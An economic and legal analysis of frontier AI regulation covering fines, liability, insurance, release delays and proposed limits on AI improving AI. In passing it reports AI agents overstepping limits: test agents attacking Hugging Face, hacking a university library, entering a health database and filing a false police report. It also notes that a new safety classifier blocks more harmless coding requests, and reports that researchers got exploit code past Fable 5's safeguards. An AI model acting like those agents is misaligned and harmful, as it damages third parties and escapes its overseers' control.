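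A shortage of staff at the regulator has opposite effects under different rules. If developers need approval, models wait in a queue. Amodei criticizes this kind of delay in his June essay, where he says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. If the government can only order models stopped, dangerous ones stay on sale because the regulator lacks the staff to build a case against them.

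The FRONTIER Act tends to allow releases. Its requirement that the largest developers use a verifier begins a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one that can take on a client, or later for companies that grow into the top tier. If no organization meets the department's standards, the requirement never takes effect, and these developers can keep releasing models without a verifier.

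## Can fines and lawsuits make unsafe development unprofitable?

A government that can't judge a model in advance can still let the developer go ahead and make it pay for breaking a rule or hurting someone. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition for crime in general in 1968. A breach doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and penalizes the company, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach.

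Anthropic is the best company to test this on because it has had to publish its accounts as it prepares to list its shares. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and press figures for its revenue come largely from unnamed sources. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which cites the company's amended filing. That is about $5.65 billion a month, or $184 million a day.

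Suppose a developer of this size could release a model a week early by skipping a test that its safety framework requires. If the model adds 10% to revenue and half of that goes to running it, the extra week is worth about $65 million. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $130 million to deter the company. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, so a single fine wouldn't deter this breach even if the state were certain to catch it.

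### Maximum fines and current revenue

The final text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bases the fine on the severity of the violation and lets only the attorney general sue for it. New York's final text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover is much higher, but it is based on the previous year's sales, so it lags behind the current sales of a fast-growing company such as Anthropic. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives the company's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion, so an EU fine this year could reach about $138 million.

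The maximum fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
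| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 |
| EU AI Act, on 2025 turnover | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act, on projected 2026 turnover | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), ordinary breach | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes for each day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), defying a stop order | $10 million per day | 78 minutes for each day |

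If the Commission has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the EU's 2025 figure would be just about enough to deter the one-week breach, and the 2026 figure would deter a head start of nearly twelve weeks. If the chance is only 10%, the 2026 figure would deter a head start of a little over two weeks.

Both American laws once had higher maximum fines: $10 million in California's SB 53, according to a State Assembly analysis, and $10 million and $30 million in New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster. But $10 million is less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue, so the cuts probably changed little for the largest developers.

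California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a better approach. Its penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. If the chance of detection were 50%, the $100 million penalty would be slightly too small to deter the breach in the example, but $300 million would be easily enough.

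A prosecutor could try to multiply the $1 million by finding many violations in one release, but would need about 130 of them at even odds. SB 53 doesn't specify that each day counts as a separate violation. The small fines do make sense for the paperwork duties, because a company that could save $200,000 by not writing a report has good reason to write it if it would otherwise face a likely $1 million fine.

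### Penalties a company can't treat as a cost

An order to stop using a model costs a developer more when the model is more valuable, so legislators don't have to guess the right size for a penalty. If a model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue and the Secretary of Commerce stopped its use for the full 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, the company would lose about $4.1 billion in sales. A one-in-ten chance of such an order is an expected loss of $410 million, more than any fine in the table except the EU's highest.

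If the company ignored the order, it would owe $10 million a day while the model brought in $92 million, so the fine alone might not stop it. The bill's threat of up to ten years in prison for willful violations makes the order hard to ignore.

Prison sentences can also punish the people who run a company, whereas shareholders pay a corporate fine. The executive who ordered a model's early release may already have collected a bonus for it. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would create criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards, according to a summary described in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). But an engineer could take the blame for a decision made higher up. Prosecutors usually have to prove what a person knew, which gives executives a reason to avoid asking about test results.

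Revoking a company's authorization to operate is harsher than stopping one model, and a regulator may hesitate to do it, as with a company license. New York's required ownership statement resembles an authorization, but *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026) sets the penalty for not filing it at $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A year of the daily penalty is $365,000, or about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

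### Cases so far

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under its frontier AI law yet. The Commission has had the power to impose fines only since August, and New York and Illinois can't impose them until January. State attorneys general have instead gone to court under older laws, mostly against OpenAI.

Florida sued OpenAI first, in June, under its law against deceptive trade practices. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, and it names Sam Altman as a defendant, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge hadn't ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google,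 Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. They want money and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. California's November suit also relies on general law.

After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It was also dealing with break-ins by its own agents at the time, so the lawsuit may have had little to do with the pause.

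Private plaintiffs have won far more money than any of these regulators. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). That is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum fine. Copyright awards can be this large because the law sets damages for each work and authors don't have to prove what they lost. Levy's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* notes that a jury can award up to $150,000 per work for willful copying. At that rate, Anthropic could in theory have owed $75 billion for 500,000 works.

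Even a penalty this large becomes less of a burden as a company grows, so a fast-growing company gains a lot by paying late. The settlement equaled almost four months of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 but only eight days' worth by the third quarter of 2026.

### How liability changes care and activity

Liability requires a company to compensate people it harms. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Both rules can give a company a reason to take precautions, but the legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that they have different effects on how much risky work it does.

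Suppose each new use of an AI agent carries an expected harm of $10 million. Precautions costing $3 million would reduce this to $2 million. A careful use therefore costs society $5 million in all. Now take a use that would earn the developer $4 million before these costs:

| Rule | Takes precautions? | Cost to the developer | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $0 | Yes |
| Negligence | Yes | $3 million | Yes |
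| Strict liability | Yes | $5 million | No |

Under negligence, the developer spends the $3 million because it would otherwise owe an expected $10 million. It then owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it goes ahead with a use that costs more than it earns. Strict liability prevents this by making the developer pay for those accidents too. It also means a jury doesn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is very hard when experts disagree about what makes a frontier model safe. A developer accused of negligence would probably point out that its rivals do no more testing than it does. That isn't a complete defense, because a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable in 1932 for lacking radios, although few tugs carried them.

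The drawback of strict liability is that developers pay for all the harm but don't collect all the benefits. If the use in the table also gave the public $20 million in free benefits, such as medical discoveries, strict liability would still stop it. This drawback seems a stronger argument for limiting strict liability to catastrophic risks than for rejecting it altogether.

Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. Sellers are liable for a defective product even if they were careful, but when the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether the seller could have used a reasonable, safer one. That is close to asking whether the seller was negligent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

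Neither version fits internal deployment well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and nobody had bought them, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence or under computer intrusion laws.

### Damage nobody can pay for or trace

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so lawsuits give it no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. At that value, the threat of lawsuits would give its owners reason to spend at most $2 billion to prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster, though prevention would be worth $10 billion to society.

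Victims would collect much less than $2 trillion, since the shares would be worth little after a disaster. The company had about $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which would cover 1.3% of a $10 trillion loss. Lawsuits would also be impossible if the disaster killed everyone.

Lawsuits also fail when victims can't prove the cause. A terrorist might get help with a weapon from two chatbots and some textbooks, then delete the records. If victims can prove a developer's part in only one in five such attacks, the developer expects to pay for a fifth of the harm it causes. A court could correct for this by awarding five times the damage in the cases victims win, but it would need some idea of how many they lose.

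California bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). But the victim still has to connect the harm to that developer's model. New York's RAISE Act expressly lets developers argue that someone else was responsible.

### Insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk before a disaster happens. Suppose the law required $100 billion of cover. A developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using all of it would pay at least $100 million a year, while one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance would pay $10 million. The riskier developer could save $90 million a year by becoming as safe as the other.

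But this works only if the insurer can tell which company is safer. Otherwise it might charge both $55 million, and neither would save anything by improving. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that every individual insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover damage on that scale, IT Masters Mag reports. Anthropic has an interest in listing every conceivable risk in a share prospectus, but insurers would have trouble proving the claim wrong.

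Pooled insurance, as used in the nuclear industry, is a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators buy a limited amount of private insurance and all contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar pool would give each frontier developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. A large enough disaster would still exhaust the pool. Price-Anderson also caps the operators' liability, so the public bears the risk above the cap unless Congress acts.

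In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the risk the developer took, so the developer would in effect pay for possible catastrophes while it still had the money.

Suppose a deployment has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a near miss that does $10 million in damage. Punitive damages of $100 billion for the near miss would give the developer an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe, and a company with $131 billion could just about pay them.

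The main legal obstacle is the size of that award, which is 10,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the damage would be constitutional. Courts also generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil would remove that requirement, which a legislature could do, but it is much less clear whether a legislature could also get around the constitutional limit.

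The Hugging Face attack seems to be the kind of case Weil had in mind. A jury would have to decide how likely a similar failure was to end in catastrophe, and expert witnesses could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. A developer facing a possible $100 billion award would have a strong incentive to hide its near misses. Weil's proposal therefore depends on strict incident reporting and an independent way to find out what happened.

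### Does liability make regulation unnecessary?

Some critics of new regulation think existing product liability law is enough. The newsletter ChinaTalk discussed this question in connection with a reply to Amodei by David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. The best argument for relying on liability is that officials don't have to know which precautions work. The developer, which knows its model best, chooses them without waiting for a permit and pays damages if it chooses badly.

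That argument works well for ordinary accidents. A company that expects to pay for bad medical advice has a reason to improve its chatbot. Google and Character.AI settled a suit in January over a teenager's suicide, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). The argument is weak for catastrophes, because the company may be unable to pay and the victims may be unable to prove the cause.

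Amodei wants both fines and lawsuits. In his November essay, quoted by Zvi, he argues that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Zvi agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because "the incentives do not line up." Amodei's standard is still negligence, so a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for the accidents that remained and could still take on too much risky work.

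Other proposals would give developers that meet an approved standard legal protection, known as a safe harbor. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally offered certified developers a defense against some injury and property claims. The version enacted in September 2026 appears to have dropped that defense, since CalMatters' list of its provisions doesn't include one. A developer could presumably still show a jury its verifier's report as evidence that it took care, but the jury could disagree. SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer no safe harbor either, since both leave other legal duties and remedies intact.

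A safe harbor would give developers a reason to hire a verifier voluntarily. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost $200 million and certification costs $30 million, it will get certified. Suppose, though, that another $50 million of safety work, beyond what the standard requires, would prevent $120 million in harm. A developer without the safe harbor would do the work to avoid paying damages, but one with full immunity would save nothing by doing it. Full immunity would therefore make safety depend on the standard, and standards for frontier AI are still weak. Protecting developers only from punitive damages would be a safer compromise, because victims could still recover their losses.

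### The suit to stop five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop the most advanced AI development before it causes a catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names as defendants Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

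The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack, which the plaintiffs say OpenAI discovered only days later. They also allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct violates California's policy of safe frontier development, creates a public nuisance and interferes with other people's computers.

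The California nonprofits want a court order barring each of five rival AI companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. The order would also prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide damages, so the case can't produce a large payout. But an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay for the harm it causes, because it would apply before the harm. It would also bind all five companies at once, whereas an agreement among them to accept the same limits could violate antitrust law.

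The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. They claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That may be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Proving the danger could be easier than usual, since the plaintiffs can quote the companies' own warnings.

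Persuading one state judge to halt a national industry is harder. In 2025, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI met safety conditions. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The five companies will probably make a similar argument. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported that a 2023 class action also asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products. The company has released many models since.

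A complete freeze therefore looks unlikely. A judge might more plausibly order a narrower remedy tied to the incidents, such as stronger containment during tests. If a judge did order a full freeze, the court would have to decide whether a model that is better at coding but worse at chemistry counts as "more capable", and find someone who could measure its capabilities.

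## How much do rules delay release?

A rule can slow the growth of AI capabilities, the release of models to customers, or the adoption of those models by other businesses. It can have a large effect on one of these and almost none on the others, but people who complain that regulation "slows AI down" often don't specify which they mean.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and releases each one a month later. A new law adds a two-month outside review before release, so customers wait three months for each finished model instead of one month. But the developer's staff can use a model from the day it is finished, including to build its successor, so they still finish one every four months. The number of releases per year also stays the same, as long as the reviewers keep up. A bank that needs a year to fit a new model into its systems might hardly notice the delay.

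ChinaTalk makes the same distinction, noting that longer waits before release don't slow the growth of capabilities. It adds about two months to its estimate of America's lead over China because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months. A delay could still slow research by reducing the revenue that pays for chips, though it could also free up computing power that would have served customers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act may still apply to models that a company keeps in-house and never releases.

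### Models that reached Europe late

The best data on release dates comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in June 2026. They examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases to regulation.

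Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model at the time. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. EU users waited 71 days for the web version while it was the top-ranked model, although European software developers could build on it immediately. Meta had the most delays, holding back about 26% of its releases in the EU. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or Britain.

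The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was behind most of the regulatory delays, rather than the AI Act, as Figueiredo (2026) also stresses. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of their data, before the Commission could enforce them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their sale. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that developers still don't have to wait for the Commission's approval, since Europe has no pre-release check.

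GovAI's figures could be too high or too low. The researchers used public sources to work out what caused the delays. These sources probably include many of the companies' own explanations, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. The researchers also compared Europe with the United States, so they would miss a delay if a European rule made a company hold back a model everywhere. The study hasn't gone through formal peer review.

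Enforcement seems to matter as much as the text of the law. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU in 2024 but planned to release them in Britain, which has similar privacy law. GovAI's researchers attribute the difference to the EU enforcing its rules more aggressively and being slow to explain how the GDPR applies to language models.

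Meta also put its European AI assistant on hold that year after privacy campaigners objected to its use of people's posts as training data. Max Schrems, who chairs the campaign group noyb, told The Decoder that Meta could have asked users for consent but "just chooses not to do so." The assistant launched in Europe in 2025 after almost a year of talks with regulators. Meta said it was text-only and hadn't been trained on EU users' data, according to The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance*. Europeans therefore got a later and more limited product, but also some of the privacy that the law is meant to protect.

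### Competition law and Siri AI

The most prominent European delay of 2026 involves competition law. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it wouldn't ship its rebuilt assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU. The company blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rival products comparable access to their devices. Apple argues that giving other assistants access to so much private data would be unsafe.

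A Commission spokesman replied that the decision "is Apple's and Apple's only." He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a way to comply, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. Apple still had no launch date in early November, as the German site iphone-ticker reported in *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*.

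Europeans have been able to use Siri AI on Macs since September. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs too, so neither can explain why European iPhones don't have it. The DMA's access duties cover Apple's iPhone and iPad software but not its Mac software, which fits Apple's explanation. But the DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI if it gives rivals access, so Apple and the Commission are both partly right.

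Some products face several obstacles at once. Meta has indefinitely postponed EU sales of its display glasses. *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Hit Regulatory Wall in Europe* (Carey, 2026) lists battery rules, AI rules and a supply shortage as the reasons. Removing only one might not get the glasses to Europe sooner.

### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The US government held up two frontier models in June 2026, although Congress hadn't passed any law on frontier AI. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and it released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the government applied export controls to both, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, even those living in the United States.

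According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. To comply, it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic investigated and found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and responses. It says the classifier blocks the technique more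 than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

If Anthropic's account is right, customers lost a model for 18 days over something older models could already do. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the flaw, though it says government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong. But officials who had only the Amazon report on 12 June couldn't have known what two weeks of testing would show. An emergency power is useful here, and the FRONTIER Act would at least require written findings and offer a hearing. The export controls could also have slowed Anthropic's research, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, but the company doesn't mention this in its post.

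Next, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request, Reuters reported. OpenAI called the restriction voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but Tom's Hardware cites unnamed sources saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without government approval. The Commerce Department cleared the wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and OpenAI launched the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

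Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. The delay may therefore have made the model safer, though Altman has good reason to speak well of officials who can delay OpenAI's next launch. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI also said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

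Both delays were short compared with the one OpenAI later imposed on itself when it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now do more than regulation to keep frontier models from Europeans. The American state laws need not delay a release, because developers can file the required report on launch day.

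### What compliance costs

There are few independent estimates of what frontier rules cost developers. The best-known figures are for a different part of the EU AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that year that a small company could pay up to €400,000, largely to set up a quality management system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that many companies already had one.

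Neither estimate would matter much to a company of Anthropic's size. Suppose frontier rules cost it $50 million a year, enough to employ 125 specialists at $400,000 each. That is about six and a half hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model earns $65 million a week, as in the earlier example of a skipped test, an 18-day delay would cost about $167 million. For the largest developers, the cost of a rule therefore depends mostly on how long it delays release.

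### Apps after the privacy law

Small companies are more sensitive to fixed costs. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and new releases then fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. The loss is so large partly because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so if half as many developers try, consumers lose some hits as well as many failures.

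These numbers are uncertain because the GDPR affected the whole store at once, which left the researchers without a clean comparison group. Other changes at the store could explain part of the fall. The estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out the value of better privacy.

Little of this applies to frontier developers. A legal bill of a few thousand euros may lead an app maker with a few hundred users to quit, but not a company spending billions on a model. The study is more relevant to businesses that adapt frontier models for particular uses, because there are many of them and most are small. A strict rule on those businesses could reduce the number of products built on frontier models without affecting the development of the models themselves.

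The GDPR may also have helped large companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their EU visitors soon after the law took effect. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

### Fewer drugs, then faster reviews

Medicine offers decades of evidence on mandatory approval. Until 1962, an American company could generally start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't objected within 60 days. Congress then required the agency's active approval, and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

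The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) studied the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. A statistical model he fitted to the earlier years predicted that the number would have stayed near 40. He concluded that the law caused the whole decline, and that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

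Peltzman's conclusion about the cause is probably too strong. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the United States and Britain. Over the 1960s that number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had a looser system. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, the American rules explain the remaining twofold fall, which is still a large effect.

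Slow approval would probably discourage AI research less than drug research. A company earns nothing from a drug it can't sell, but a frontier developer can use an unreleased model in its own research. However, a frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a one-year wait could cost its developer most of the sales it expected. The same wait would cost a drug company a modest part of its sales, because a drug can sell for decades.

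Congress later tried to speed up drug reviews. From 1992 companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost no more than 56,000 to drugs that were approved under the program and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

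The deadlines may have caused some of that harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs it approved at other times. The estimate is based on few withdrawals, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. The FDA also disputed some of the data.

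For frontier models, the drug evidence supports paying for more reviewers but gives a reason to be wary of approval deadlines. The favorable balance of benefits over harms that Philipson and colleagues found is less reassuring for AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it until regulators withdraw it, and its victims are seldom more than a small share of the population, but the harm from a single model that caused a catastrophe could outweigh the benefits of many early releases.

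### Can rules speed up adoption?

Some buyers wait because they can't judge a new technology themselves. A hospital may not want a diagnostic model until someone it trusts has tested it, and a bank may want to know who pays for the model's mistakes. A rule that settles these questions could delay a model's release but still lead these buyers to adopt it sooner.

Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) found evidence of this trade-off in coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. European regulators required much less testing than American regulators, so new stents reached patients earlier in Europe. But European doctors were still learning how well a stent worked after it went on sale, while American doctors mostly knew from the trials. Grennan and Town estimated that the American testing requirement was close to ideal and that Europeans would have gained from more testing.

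Clear rules can also shorten approval. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first medical device of a new kind spent 34% longer in American review than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. The technology's novelty explained little of the gap, but approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. Similarly, GovAI's researchers suggest that delays to language model releases in Europe became rarer partly because regulators had clarified how privacy law applies.

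Surveys on AI give weaker support. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% said AI needs regulation, but they won't necessarily use more AI once it is regulated. In Germany, about half of the companies in a 2025 survey by Bitkom, a technology trade association, named legal hurdles and uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI. A company could give that answer because it wants clearer rules or because it wants fewer.

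The most direct test, however, suggests that a new rule is more likely to slow adoption at first than to speed it up. In an experiment by Yong Suk Lee and colleagues with more than a thousand American managers, those who read about possible AI regulations planned to adopt AI in fewer parts of their business than those who didn't. The experiment measured intentions rather than purchases, and a manager who reads about a new duty sees its burden long before any benefit from safer products.

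Buyers probably care more about predictability than about a few weeks' delay. A business that built a product on Fable 5 in the first three days after the model's release lost access without warning and didn't know when it would return. Anthropic later called for "a durable, transparent process" that would give users certainty about access. A company can plan around a two-month review it knows about in advance, but it may hesitate to depend on a model the government could withdraw without notice.

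## What would a limit on AI improving AI forbid?

Rules on release don't stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Several members of Congress want to directly restrict recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. They worry most about the fully automated version, in which no human takes part. Anthropic warned in June that AI would soon be able to advance itself without people, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

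Developers already use AI to improve AI in small ways. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test code, had sped up one piece of the chip code used to train its Gemini models by 23%, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. Hardly anyone would want to forbid this. At the other extreme, a model would choose the research questions, run the experiments and train its successor with no person involved. In an intermediate case, a researcher sets a goal in the evening, and agents choose and run hundreds of experiments overnight.

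A ban would have to draw a line somewhere in this range. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation in general, asks whether it would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

### Three places to draw the line

A law could look at how far people are involved, how much of the research AI does, or how capable the model is. Suppose AI does 30% of a company's research, and the model it uses is above the capability line. The three rules then treat the same work very differently:

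| Work | People must choose the experiments and approve the results | AI may do at most half of the company's research | No model above a set capability may do AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model speeds up chip code and an engineer checks it | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A model grades answers in a project that researchers planned, to train a less harmful model | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
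| Agents choose and run experiments overnight | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| A model builds its successor without people | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

Only the rule on human involvement distinguishes the chip code from the self-built successor, but a company can satisfy that rule by involving a person who does very little. If agents propose 400 changes a day and one engineer has eight hours to approve them, the engineer can spend an average of 72 seconds on each.

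The case for limiting AI's share of research is stronger than the table suggests. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI can do part of it almost instantly. If AI does half, the project takes 50 days, so research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90%, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. A 50% cap would therefore limit the speed-up to about twofold, provided people don't get faster at their part.

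But a company-wide cap would allow a small, fully automated project. A cap on each project would ban it, but would also ban the chip code if the model wrote most of it. The company also has to decide what to count, because a model might write 90% of the code and run every experiment while people make nearly all the decisions about what to study.

Better data would help with this. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would have the federal standards institute NIST track AI self-improvement, but would not forbid any of it. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

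A capability line is easier to check because inspectors can test the model instead of watching the researchers. But it also covers harmless and useful work. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and grades answers and the company uses the results to train a less harmful model. Under a strict capability line, developers would have to do this kind of safety work with weaker models.

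The most sensible rule would probably leave weaker models alone and, for models above a capability threshold, require people to choose the experiments and approve the results. That would allow both the chip code and the safety grading. Lorica considers a related rule, requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor, more practical than a ban. He doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

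### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

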